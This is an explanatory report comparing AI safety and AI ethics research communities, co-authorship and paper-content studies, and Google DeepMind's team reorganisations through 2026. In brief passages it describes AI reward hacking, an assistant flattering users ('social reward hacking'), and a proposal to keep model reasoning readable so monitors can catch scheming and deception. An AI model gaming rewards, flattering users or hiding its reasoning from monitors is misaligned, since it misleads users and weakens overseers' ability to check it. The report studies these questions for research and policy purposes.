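# Workplaces where AI safety and AI ethics researchers work side by side

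## The two research communities and how far apart they are

AI safety and AI ethics are both fields of research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. AI safety researchers work on keeping advanced AI systems under control and preventing catastrophic accidents or misuse. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, rights and the social harms of AI systems, chiefly those already in use. Both fields have older roots, but *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates their consolidation to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to adopt AI systems. They have since developed largely separately. Their researchers tend to come from different disciplines, publish in different places and write with different people, and some have argued in public about whose concerns deserve attention.

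A few employers have nevertheless hired from both fields, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office, and the University of Cambridge. To judge whether sharing an employer brings the two groups closer, we need to know roughly how far apart they are in general.

### What each community studies

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that people might fail to control a machine more intelligent than themselves, and that this could lead to human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned this concern into an engineering agenda with five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (collecting the training reward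 without doing the intended task), scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot fully check), safe exploration, and distributional shift (conditions in use that differ from those in training).

Much AI safety research is now called alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. Safety researchers mostly experiment on models. They attack a model to see whether its safeguards hold (red-teaming), and they try to trace the computations inside it (mechanistic interpretability).

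AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. It gained momentum once deployed systems began causing harms that researchers could document. Ethics researchers often study systems that sort people, such as software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces. They ask whether a system treats some groups worse than others, who answers for its errors, and what recourse a rejected applicant has. They also study the people who label training data, the environmental costs of AI and the collection of personal data without consent. Their methods include statistical measures of fairness, audits, interviews, and participatory design, in which the people affected help shape the system. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found participatory methods almost entirely absent from safety papers, and most forms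 of mechanistic interpretability only in those papers.

The two communities use different methods because they explain failures differently. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, safety researchers often attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers attribute it to institutions and technologies that perpetuate old inequities. A safety researcher therefore looks for a better training signal, while an ethics researcher is likely to ask who chose the signal and whose interests it serves.

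The two fields also publish differently. The best-known ethics venues are two peer-reviewed conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety researchers use the large machine-learning conferences, but much of their work appears in preprints, in reports from AI companies and on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Anyone who measures the safety field by its conference papers will therefore miss part of it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) lists web forums and career advising among the means by which the field formed, along with forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Informal publishing is fast, but *An Alignment Journal*, a proposal for a peer-reviewed outlet, says that online work seldom gets deep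 expert review unless it is very popular, and that workshop papers do little for a career. *The Alignment Journal* introduces the staff and parent organisation that the journal has since acquired.

Even the definitions are open to dispute. On one account, AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so an audit of a biased hiring tool would qualify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this account appealing but note that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations describe their field. The published research is broader than those descriptions might suggest. In a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found that the largest group dealt with systems that perform badly on noisy or unusual data. They searched in November 2023 and left out web forums, where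 discussion of catastrophe may well be more common.

### What each holds against the other

The main complaint against AI safety is that it distracts from present harms. Critics argue that money, talent and attention are limited, so effort spent on improbable catastrophes comes at the expense of people whom AI systems already harm, many of them in marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It reached a wide audience in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, recall that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also working to reduce AI's risks to society. These critics thought the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored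 harm the industry was already causing.

Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics proposals are too vague to implement. An engineer may fully agree with a call for justice or inclusivity and still not know what to change in a model's architecture or training. Roytburg and Miller call this complaint the scoping argument.

Neither complaint fits the research literature very well. If noisy data is the most common subject of peer-reviewed safety papers, much of that work concerns systems that exist now. Ethics researchers have produced fairness metrics, standard documents for describing datasets and models, and mathematical work on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, all of which engineers can use. The distraction argument is harder to dismiss because it is about where funds and public attention go, and a survey of paper topics cannot settle that. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the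 influence of funding among the questions they leave open.

There is also some evidence that working researchers disagree less about the risks than the public quarrel suggests. Bo and colleagues asked 93 safety and ethics researchers to rate four scenarios, including skill erosion, biased decisions and human extinction. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers gave similar ratings of how severe the risks were, and their ratings differed only on imminence, which governance researchers rated higher. Technical researchers did, however, work across disciplines significantly less often than the others. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists to bring the two fields together, so their sample probably included few people with no patience for the other side.

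### What sharing a workplace can mean

Two researchers may share only an employer. The same leadership sets their organisation's priorities, but they belong to different teams and may report through different chains of managers, which affects their access, budget and independence. A shared team is a closer arrangement, with one manager and one set of hiring decisions. A shared project is closer still, because the researchers have to agree on a question, a method and usually a text. One arrangement does not guarantee another, since members of a team can work for years without writing anything together, and people at different universities often write joint papers.

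The distinction matters because people who recommend shared workplaces do not always recommend the same thing. Bristow and colleagues want what they call holistic institutions, in which different teams or departments take responsibility for different concerns. Researchers in these institutions would share only an employer. This might end a dispute over priorities by making someone responsible for each concern, but it would not oblige anyone to collaborate.

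Having both kinds of researcher might have three effects on the companies, government bodies and university that have hired from both fields. It might change whom they hire. It might change what they study, and counts of company publications provide some indirect evidence on this. It might also reduce hostility between the two groups, since contact theory holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially under certain conditions. One effect could occur without the others. For example, a shared budget could change hiring without softening the views of people who never meet.

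### Who writes with whom

Joint papers are the easiest form of collaboration to count. Roytburg and Miller looked for them among 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, but the twelve also included FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They narrowed the set to 11,831 papers by searching for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to filter out papers whose titles and abstracts suggested they were not mainly about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

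The keyword search alone would have been unreliable. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, it found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model did much better. In a sample of 120 of its decisions, one human annotator agreed with 109 and another with 113.

Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper pure safety if all its keyword matches came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labelled authors the same way, taking each person's papers together. Their author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection.

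Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship links stay within a community. This share is their measure of homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself. They describe it as more than four in five collaborations taking place between authors "exclusively focused" on one field or the other.

That description is hard to reconcile with another of the study's figures. Of the 4,564 repeat authors, 2,328 (51%) have a mixed record, while only 27% are purely safety authors and 22% purely ethics authors. The study's definitions also rule out any paper written jointly by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author, because it would put both kinds of keyword, or the wrong kind, on at least one author's record. Homophily among pure authors alone would therefore have been 100%.

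The percentages for each field suggest how the overall figure of 83.1% was calculated. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are with their own side. For every 100 links across the divide, this implies about 277 links among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors. That makes 491 links out of 591, or 83.1%, if everyone counts as either safety or ethics. Some of those people must have a record in both fields, so the calculation probably assigned mixed authors to the side they lean towards, or used looser labels than the ones described. Either way, the figure measures how often people with similar leanings write together, not how many collaborations involve specialists who never work in the other field.

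Part of the 83.1% is also an effect of the method. Two people who write a safety paper together both gain a safety record, so co-authors automatically resemble each other to some extent. Roytburg and Miller randomly reassigned the labels 1,000 times and found that real homophily was far above chance. But random labels also remove the automatic resemblance, so the test cannot separate it from a preference for working with similar researchers. The direction of the finding is believable, but its exact size is less reliable.

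A comparison with random labels is more useful for the study's other well-known figure, which concerns the paths that connect authors through joint papers. Of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author, 58.0% run through the top 1% of authors by number of connections, about 46 people. Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a handful of brokers and would collapse without them.

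However, when they kept the network unchanged and shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Even if the same researchers were split into two arbitrary groups, more than half of the paths between the groups would run through the same few people. Only about five percentage points are due to the divide between safety and ethics. That difference is statistically significant but small, and most of the dependence on brokers is a general feature of how these researchers write papers. A second comparison supports this. When they kept each author's number of links constant but rewired the links at random, the figure fell to 38.3%, so the real network depends on its hubs more than the number of links alone would require.

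Cross-field connections were also about as fragile with shuffled field labels as with the real ones. With the 50 best-connected authors removed, the top 1% carried 13.2% of the cross-field paths in the real data and 14.1% with shuffled labels. With 100 removed, both figures were zero. An employer that recruited a few of these people to connect the two fields would be hiring people who connect nearly everyone, within each field as well as across them.

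The divide looks smaller when measured by distance in the network, which is probably a fairer measure. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The share is 23.6% among pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% among pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of another ethics author. Safety authors look more tightly connected to one another than ethics authors do. By seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the within-field average is no longer statistically significant.

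### What the papers discuss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the text of the papers because people can read and answer one another without writing papers together. The latest version of their study, from October 2026, covers 3,555 papers. The ethics papers come from AIES and FAccT, and the safety papers come from the researchers' earlier review, extended with work from 35 laboratories and other sources and from individual authors.

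Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, whether to attack them or build on them. Integration is how far it brings both fields' concerns into one frame. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four combinations, which they call modes of engagement. In radical confrontation, a paper engages with the other field to reject its framing. In disengagement, it neither engages with the other field's positions nor integrates the two fields' concerns. In compartmentalized coexistence, it presents both fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements. In critical bridging, it works through those disagreements towards a joint treatment of a problem.

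| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

These counts exclude nineteen papers that had no full text online. Of the rest, 95.4% fall under disengagement and 59 papers fall under critical bridging.

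Disengagement is a broad category and need not involve ill will. A paper on training a robot arm to avoid collisions has no reason to discuss the politics of facial recognition. The scoring rules were also strict. An ethics paper about alignment methods received the lowest engagement score unless it discussed safety as a field. There is also no baseline, because nobody has applied the same scales to two neighbouring fields on good terms. It is quite possible that 95% of their papers would count as disengaged too.

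Researchers in the two fields often study the same subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both groups working on the opacity of models, the weakness of benchmarks, gaps in governance, and malicious use, though often for different reasons. On governance, ethics papers tend to focus on who is liable, while safety papers focus on whether a system will stay reliable throughout its life. The two fields' papers have become more similar in wording over the years, mainly because the wording of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose more uniform, may account for some of the recent change.

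Among papers that engage with the other field, ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject its framing outright. Safety papers more often mention ethical concerns alongside their own without going further. The two fields meet most directly on value alignment, the question of whose values a system should follow. About three in ten critical bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten disengaged papers. A fifth of disengaged papers address technical robustness, but none of the 59 bridging papers do.

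GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, read the papers and assigned the scores behind all these counts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored some of the papers themselves, taking all 172 that the model had first placed outside disengagement and a random 100 that it had placed inside. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. Where they differed from the model, they read its stated reasons and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them, and kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore show how far the model's explanations persuaded the two researchers, and are not a second, independent check on its scores.

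The small categories are the most exposed to error. The model classified about 3,260 papers as disengagement with no human check. If 2% of those were misclassified, about 65 papers would be missing from the other categories, more than the total in critical bridging. An error of that size would not change the finding that most papers ignore the other field, but it would make a precise count of the exceptions unreliable.

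### The missing comparison

Neither study compares researchers who share an employer with researchers who do not. Roytburg and Miller analyze who wrote with whom, but not whether the authors worked in the same building. They suspect that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, but they did not test this at any institution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh address only the bridging of problems and leave the bridging of communities to sociological and anthropological fieldwork. Their collection of papers would also be hard to use for comparing researchers by employer, because the sources of its safety papers include Anthropic, DeepMind and the British government's institute, while its ethics papers come from two conferences.

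There are hints that employers affect how researchers collaborate. In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of doctoral students in social science mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They found that the leading AI companies were surprisingly insular and that a few researchers with several affiliations held the network together. The result is provisional, since they published it with a request for help in checking the data, and it covers only safety research. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers, some of whom said that collaboration is easier when institutions support exchange between disciplines, while others said they had no such support. These are insiders' accounts, and most of the interviewees were at universities.

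Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered data, so someone could run a better test by adding each author's employer and checking whether links between the fields are more common inside organisations that have both. The result could still reflect a selection effect, meaning that the people who chose these workplaces, or were chosen for them, were already different. An ethics researcher who takes a job at a company full of safety researchers, for example, may already have been unusually willing to work with them. To separate this from the effect of the workplace itself, one would have to follow the same people from before they joined, or find an employer that merged or split its teams for reasons unrelated to how well they got on.

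## Google DeepMind: ethics and safety teams joined, then partly separated

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and develops its Gemini models. Google has both merged and split groups of safety and ethics staff there, so the laboratory comes closer than most employers to offering the comparison that the co-authorship studies lack. Google's stated reasons for these changes concerned speed, product quality and access to the models, not how well the groups got on. But nobody appears to have compared the same researchers' work before and after the changes. The evidence consists of reorganisation notices, joint papers, and accounts by staff and managers.

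### How the teams came together

DeepMind began as an independent company in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, joined in 2017. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* reports that he was for a time the only philosopher at a leading AI company. According to Google Workspace, Gabriel had taught at Oxford and worked at the United Nations, and was part of DeepMind's ethics team. At this stage, technical safety researchers worked on a separate team. One of their leaders wanted close links with the governance researchers and the ethics team so that the groups could design technical and institutional safeguards together.

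In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI group in its research division, to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Fortune (2023) described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in AI, and quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying it would speed up progress. Google also promised that the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". But the merger left out the Responsible AI teams in Google Research. That division's Ethical AI team had lost its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in 2020 and 2021.

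Those Responsible AI teams moved into Google DeepMind in April 2024. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the teams would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility staff to its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing. Google was therefore already dividing this work between the laboratory and the wider company.

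The timing suggests a further motive. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reports that Google had paused Gemini's image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures that sometimes replaced white people with people of other races. AI ethics researchers commonly study how systems represent different groups, and they have a better chance of catching such a failure early if they work beside the developers. But Pichai's note mentions neither the episode nor bringing ethics and safety researchers together. His aim was to connect responsibility staff with the people building models, and any closer contact with safety researchers was a by-product.

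### An evaluation framework with room for both fields

Six months before that move, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way of testing AI that drew on both traditions. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) observe that most tests examine a model in isolation, although the harm it does depends on who uses it and where. They propose sociotechnical evaluation, which means testing an AI system together with its users and social setting, as well as testing the model alone.

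Part of the idea comes from system safety, an engineering approach. Older safety methods looked for ways each component of a process could fail and added up the results. This works poorly where people and software interact freely, because an accident can happen even when every component does what its designers intended. Weidinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and divide evaluation into three layers, each adding more context. They use misinformation as their example.

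The capability layer concerns the AI system and its technical parts. To estimate how likely the system is to produce false statements, testers can give it a fixed set of questions, have people try to provoke errors, check whether it performs worse in other languages or on other topics, and inspect the training data. They can't estimate from this how often people are misled, because a user might notice the error or never rely on the answer.

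The human interaction layer concerns the people who use the system or see its output. Researchers could have participants read false output and then measure what they believe. The result may depend on who the participants are, what they want from the system, and whether the application clearly labels synthetic content. Weidinger and colleagues also cite research which found that people believe synthetic misinformation more readily in video than in text. Some effects may appear only after long use, so a single session can miss them.

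The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. At this layer, evaluators ask whether AI-generated falsehoods damage public knowledge or trust in shared media. That depends partly on how people expect information to be shared and on whether fact-checking institutions exist. An effect too small to detect in individual users can still matter when millions of people use a system. This layer is the hardest to measure because many other things influence public trust. Before a system's release, evaluators have only forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies.

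Weidinger and colleagues list, among misinformation harms, an incident that shows why a test at one layer cannot replace tests at the others. An AI-generated image spread on Twitter and led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown that an image generator could make such a picture, and an experiment could have measured how many viewers took it for a photograph. Neither would have shown that newsrooms would repeat the story or that traders would react to it.

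Evaluators can work on all the layers at the same time, and the layers affect one another. For example, the people who label training data bring their own opinions and backgrounds to the task, so social conditions influence what a model can do.

The framework includes methods from both communities. Much of what safety researchers do, such as red-teaming, belongs mainly to the capability layer, while the interviews, user studies and social research common in AI ethics belong mainly to the other two. Weidinger and colleagues also put malicious use and the loss of meaningful human control in the same list of harms as stereotyping, privacy leaks and the exploitation of data workers. The three questions also apply easily to a typical safety concern. Someone worried about biological weapons could ask whether a model gives correct instructions, whether a novice could follow them, and whether controls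 on dangerous materials would stop the novice anyway.

To see which layers existing tests covered, Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most measured capability, and tests of human interaction or systemic impact were rare. Three-quarters examined text, only four dealt with audio, and none dealt with video. Even the better-covered subjects had large gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 covered text only, and 17% dealt with associations between occupations and two genders. Few or none looked at religion, disability or social class.

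The survey also found particularly few tests for the spread of private or hazardous information, threats to human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. These areas include concerns of both fields, so the shortage affected both. The survey is now out of date as a description of current practice, and it covered only published evaluations known to one group of people. A count of tests also does not show how informative each one is, since a single long study of users may be more informative than a dozen question sets.

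### Who wrote the joint papers

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) makes Google DeepMind's most explicit case for combining the two fields. It describes how the company tested Gemini, particularly Gemini Ultra, its largest version at the time. Of the report's nineteen authors, sixteen worked at Google DeepMind and three at Google Research. The two senior authors were Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, and William Isaac, who had also co-written the three-layer framework.

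The report lists its authors' employers but not their teams, so their fields have to be inferred from their other publications. Sebastian Farquhar had written with DeepMind safety researchers about how hard it is to discover what a language model knows, which is an alignment problem. Lisa Anne Hendricks, Gabriel and Isaac had published a paper at FAccT, the ethics conference, on how AI evaluations represent people. By this rough test, the report brought together specialists in both safety and ethics.

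The report mainly argues that the two fields can share methods even when their researchers worry about different things. It distinguishes established harms, such as bias, privacy violations and risks to children, from emerging risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Different research communities usually study each group, but the report found that testing for both was "largely a shared enterprise". Both need valid measurements, secure handling of sensitive material, and someone with the authority to act on the results.

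In development evaluations, the people building a model test it repeatedly to guide improvements. Before the company decides whether to release the model, testers run assurance evaluations using prompts the developers have never seen. Without this separation, developers could improve a model's score without making it safer, whether the test concerns hate speech or weapons.

The report does not assign credit, but each field's contribution is visible in places. The idea of examining a model's internal activations as well as its answers comes from work close to alignment and interpretability, including Farquhar's. The call for experiments with users, and for measuring social and environmental effects, continues the sociotechnical framework. In one documented case, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff that reviews work on both ethical and safety grounds,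 examined early models that handled images as well as text. The reviews showed a need for better ways to measure discrimination in such models, which prompted new work on evaluation methods. A separate AGI Safety Council dealt with extreme risks, so the company had not merged all of its oversight.

The report's praise for collaboration should carry limited weight because employees were describing their own company's practice and didn't compare it with any other arrangement. They also give no example of a dispute between the fields or how it was resolved. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification, the report is probably closer to compartmentalized coexistence than to critical bridging, because it presents both kinds of risk side by side without working through the disagreements over priorities.

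The report is also poor evidence that the April 2024 reorganisation led to collaboration. The work it describes came earlier, since Google had already released Gemini Ultra by then. Three of its authors worked in a different division, so people with a common task were already working across the organisational boundary.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) was a much larger project, with 57 authors. Gabriel was the first author, and the others included the technical safety researchers Zachary Kenton and Victoria Krakovna, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and two senior managers, Helen King and James Manyika. Seven of the 57, including Dafoe, Gabriel, Isaac and Weidinger, also worked on the holistic evaluation report, which suggests that a fairly small group did much to connect the ethics and safety researchers.

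The Next Web describes the 267-page report's main idea as a new account of alignment, in which alignment is a relationship between four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can therefore follow its user's instructions and still be badly aligned. For instance, it might favor its developer over the user, or the user over everyone else.

The report's treatment of flattery shows an idea passing between the fields. Gabriel adapts the term "reward hacking", which describes a mechanism studied in AI safety, and uses "social reward hacking" for an assistant that flatters people because it has learned to please them. An ethicist would recognise the resulting harm, a relationship that works against the user's interests.

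A long author list can still make a collaboration look closer than it was. In a co-authorship network like the one Roytburg and Miller built, a single paper by 57 people would create 1,596 links between pairs of co-authors, even if most of those pairs never exchanged a draft. The two papers show that safety and ethics researchers at Google DeepMind were willing to put their names to the same text, but not how often they changed one another's minds.

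### Gabriel's team and its influence on products

Gabriel had been trying to connect the fields since before the mergers. In a 2020 paper on values and alignment, he separated the problem of making a machine follow a set of values from that of choosing them. He argued that choosing them is the harder problem, because people disagree deeply about what is right. This gave a political philosopher a place in alignment research, since political philosophy has long looked for fair ways to handle disagreement.

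Gabriel's group is called the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART), a name that covers both fields. Matija Franklin, one of its research scientists, also co-wrote the report on assistants. Franklin studies the likely effects of advanced AI on society, how to align AI with human values, and how companies should design and deploy AI agents, according to a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Franklin's link to MATS means that at least one member of the team also has ties to the safety community outside Google.

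The clearest report of the team's influence on Google's products comes from The Next Web, which reports that Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of Gabriel's work. But this is a single example from a journalistic profile, and lawyers, product managers and public criticism may also have contributed. Stronger evidence of influence would be a recommendation that delayed a release or lost the company a contract.

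There are reasons to doubt that ethicists at Google DeepMind have that kind of power. The Next Web's profile raises the question of whether they can resist commercial pressure in a race that Hassabis has called "wartime". King, who sets the lab's responsible AI strategy, compared the job to making a knife, whose maker cannot control how people use it but can cover the blade and warn them. In this comparison, ethicists can only add safeguards and warnings to a product that the company is already going to make.

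Jennifer Prendki, a former head of AI data at DeepMind, was more critical in an interview with The Transmitter (2025). Her team prepared the data for training Gemini, and she was responsible for deciding which data went into the models. She described being surrounded by computer scientists who were confident that they knew what intelligence should be like, and argued that the field needed ethicists "making decisions". By her account, the choice of training data, which greatly affects a model's behaviour, did not belong to an ethicist. This is one person's recollection, and Prendki expected to be an outlier.

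A dispute over military work showed that the limits apply to safety researchers too. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, recounts that in February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it signed a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of internal advocacy, including an attempt to win over Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. A group of London staff began campaigning for union recognition.

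Their objections span both fields. The letter concerned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which involve both human control of machines and civil rights. A safety researcher left over a decision that many ethics researchers would also have opposed. Staff from the two fields can evidently agree in opposing management, though nothing in these accounts links that agreement to having worked together. In the 2024 note announcing the Responsible AI teams' move, Pichai had already given management's view of such disputes, writing that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

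Google DeepMind has hired another philosopher, Shevlin, who says he works at both the company and the University of Cambridge on machine minds and relationships between people and AI. IBTimes UK's *Is Big Tech Teaching Machines To Be Conscious?* calls the appointment a major shift towards building philosophy into research, but this is an exaggeration because Gabriel had arrived in 2017. Shevlin's subject is newer than the practice of hiring philosophers, since machine consciousness is outside the usual agendas of both safety and ethics research.

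### The 2026 transfer

The next reorganisation began in August 2026, when Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, would lead it and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

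Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. One said reporting lines had been shifting away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. The engineers spoke anonymously and had several other grievances, including missed deadlines and long hours, so their view may not be typical.

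Later that month, staff learned that Google would move the AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) credits the story to Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen the internal email. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gives early September as the date and calls the transfer part of a wider reorganisation.

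The team worked on both safety and ethics. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Journal's reporting, explains that the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Testing for such risks is a typical concern of AI safety, while the chatbot research is close to the human interaction layer of the three-layer framework. Google was therefore moving a mixed team away from the laboratory that builds the models, not separating its ethicists from its safety researchers.

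Members of the team feared losing independence and access. They worried that they would see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to spot threats or even ask the right research questions. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused. These requests are stronger evidence of concern than a complaint on a message board, because the people who made them were prepared to change jobs. The reports do not say how many of the 90 asked.

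Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". According to a Russian-language report, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), King, who leads the team, gave assurances that it would keep its line of work, size, and access to DeepMind and computing resources. King also said that publishing research outside the company would remain important and continue to be supported.

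There is a reasonable case for putting some distance between testers and developers. The holistic evaluation report called for assurance tests to be kept at arm's length so that developers could not tailor a model to them. Testers who do not answer to the head of Gemini may also find it easier to deliver bad news about Gemini. But global affairs is an odd place to look for independence, because its job is to represent Google to governments. A finding that a new model could help someone build a weapon, or that a chatbot harms some of its users, is awkward for people in that role.

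The transfer also goes against Google's reasoning from two years earlier, when Pichai wanted responsibility staff closer to where the company builds its models. Staff may keep formal access under new managers, as King promised, but find informal access harder. People who share a laboratory hear about a planned change to a model before anyone files a request to test it. If testers and developers disagree, the first manager they have in common is now above the laboratory. King's promises about size, access and publication are at least specific enough for staff to check.

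These accounts all date from late August, before the transfer was due. They show that Google had decided on the move and told its employees, but not that it happened on schedule. They also do not include how many of the 90 had come from Google Research in 2024, so it would be wrong to assume that Google was simply reversing the earlier merger.

### The teams that stayed, and the DeepMind Institute

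The refused requests show that some research teams were to remain in Google DeepMind. Technical safety was probably among them. *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report from 19 September, still describes Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan as DeepMind safety researchers. The journalist mentions this only in passing, but the report postdates the planned transfer. The position of Gabriel's team, HEART, is less clear. As a research group, it may not have belonged to the responsibility team, but no account of the transfer mentions it.

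If technical safety stayed and the responsibility team left, researchers who study how to control future systems would still work at DeepMind, while many of those who test current models, for weapons risks as well as for effects on users, would report elsewhere in Google. The two groups would still share an employer, but a joint project would need the agreement of managers in two divisions.

On 16 September, shortly after the transfer was due, Google launched the DeepMind Institute, an outlet for discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. The institute's directors are Hassabis, Manyika and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who is also the institute's managing editor. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the institute aims to make complex research accessible to the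 public and to show a range of views. The directors expect contributors from Google and elsewhere to disagree. According to the summary in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), their launch essay lists cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns and possible loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one.

Despite its name, the DeepMind Institute is a platform for essays, not a research department. It tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view. That gives contributors some freedom, but it also means Google has not committed to acting on what they write.

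In one of the first essays, Shah and Dragan argue for keeping AI reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. According to Сизов, they suggest that regulators might limit how much computation a model can do without leaving a readable trace, or require developers to prove that a less transparent system is just as easy to monitor. In others, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption, Stephen Cave considers what kind of society people should want AGI to bring about, and Hassabis proposes an American-led body to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

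Safety, economics and philosophy thus appear side by side, but none of these essays is mainly about discrimination, privacy or the other harms of present systems that occupy most AI ethics researchers. Contributors from different fields also wrote separate essays, Shah and Dragan on monitoring and Cave on the good society. Unlike the 2024 reports, such a platform does not require contributors to agree on a question or a method.

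## Anthropic: a societal-impacts team inside a safety company

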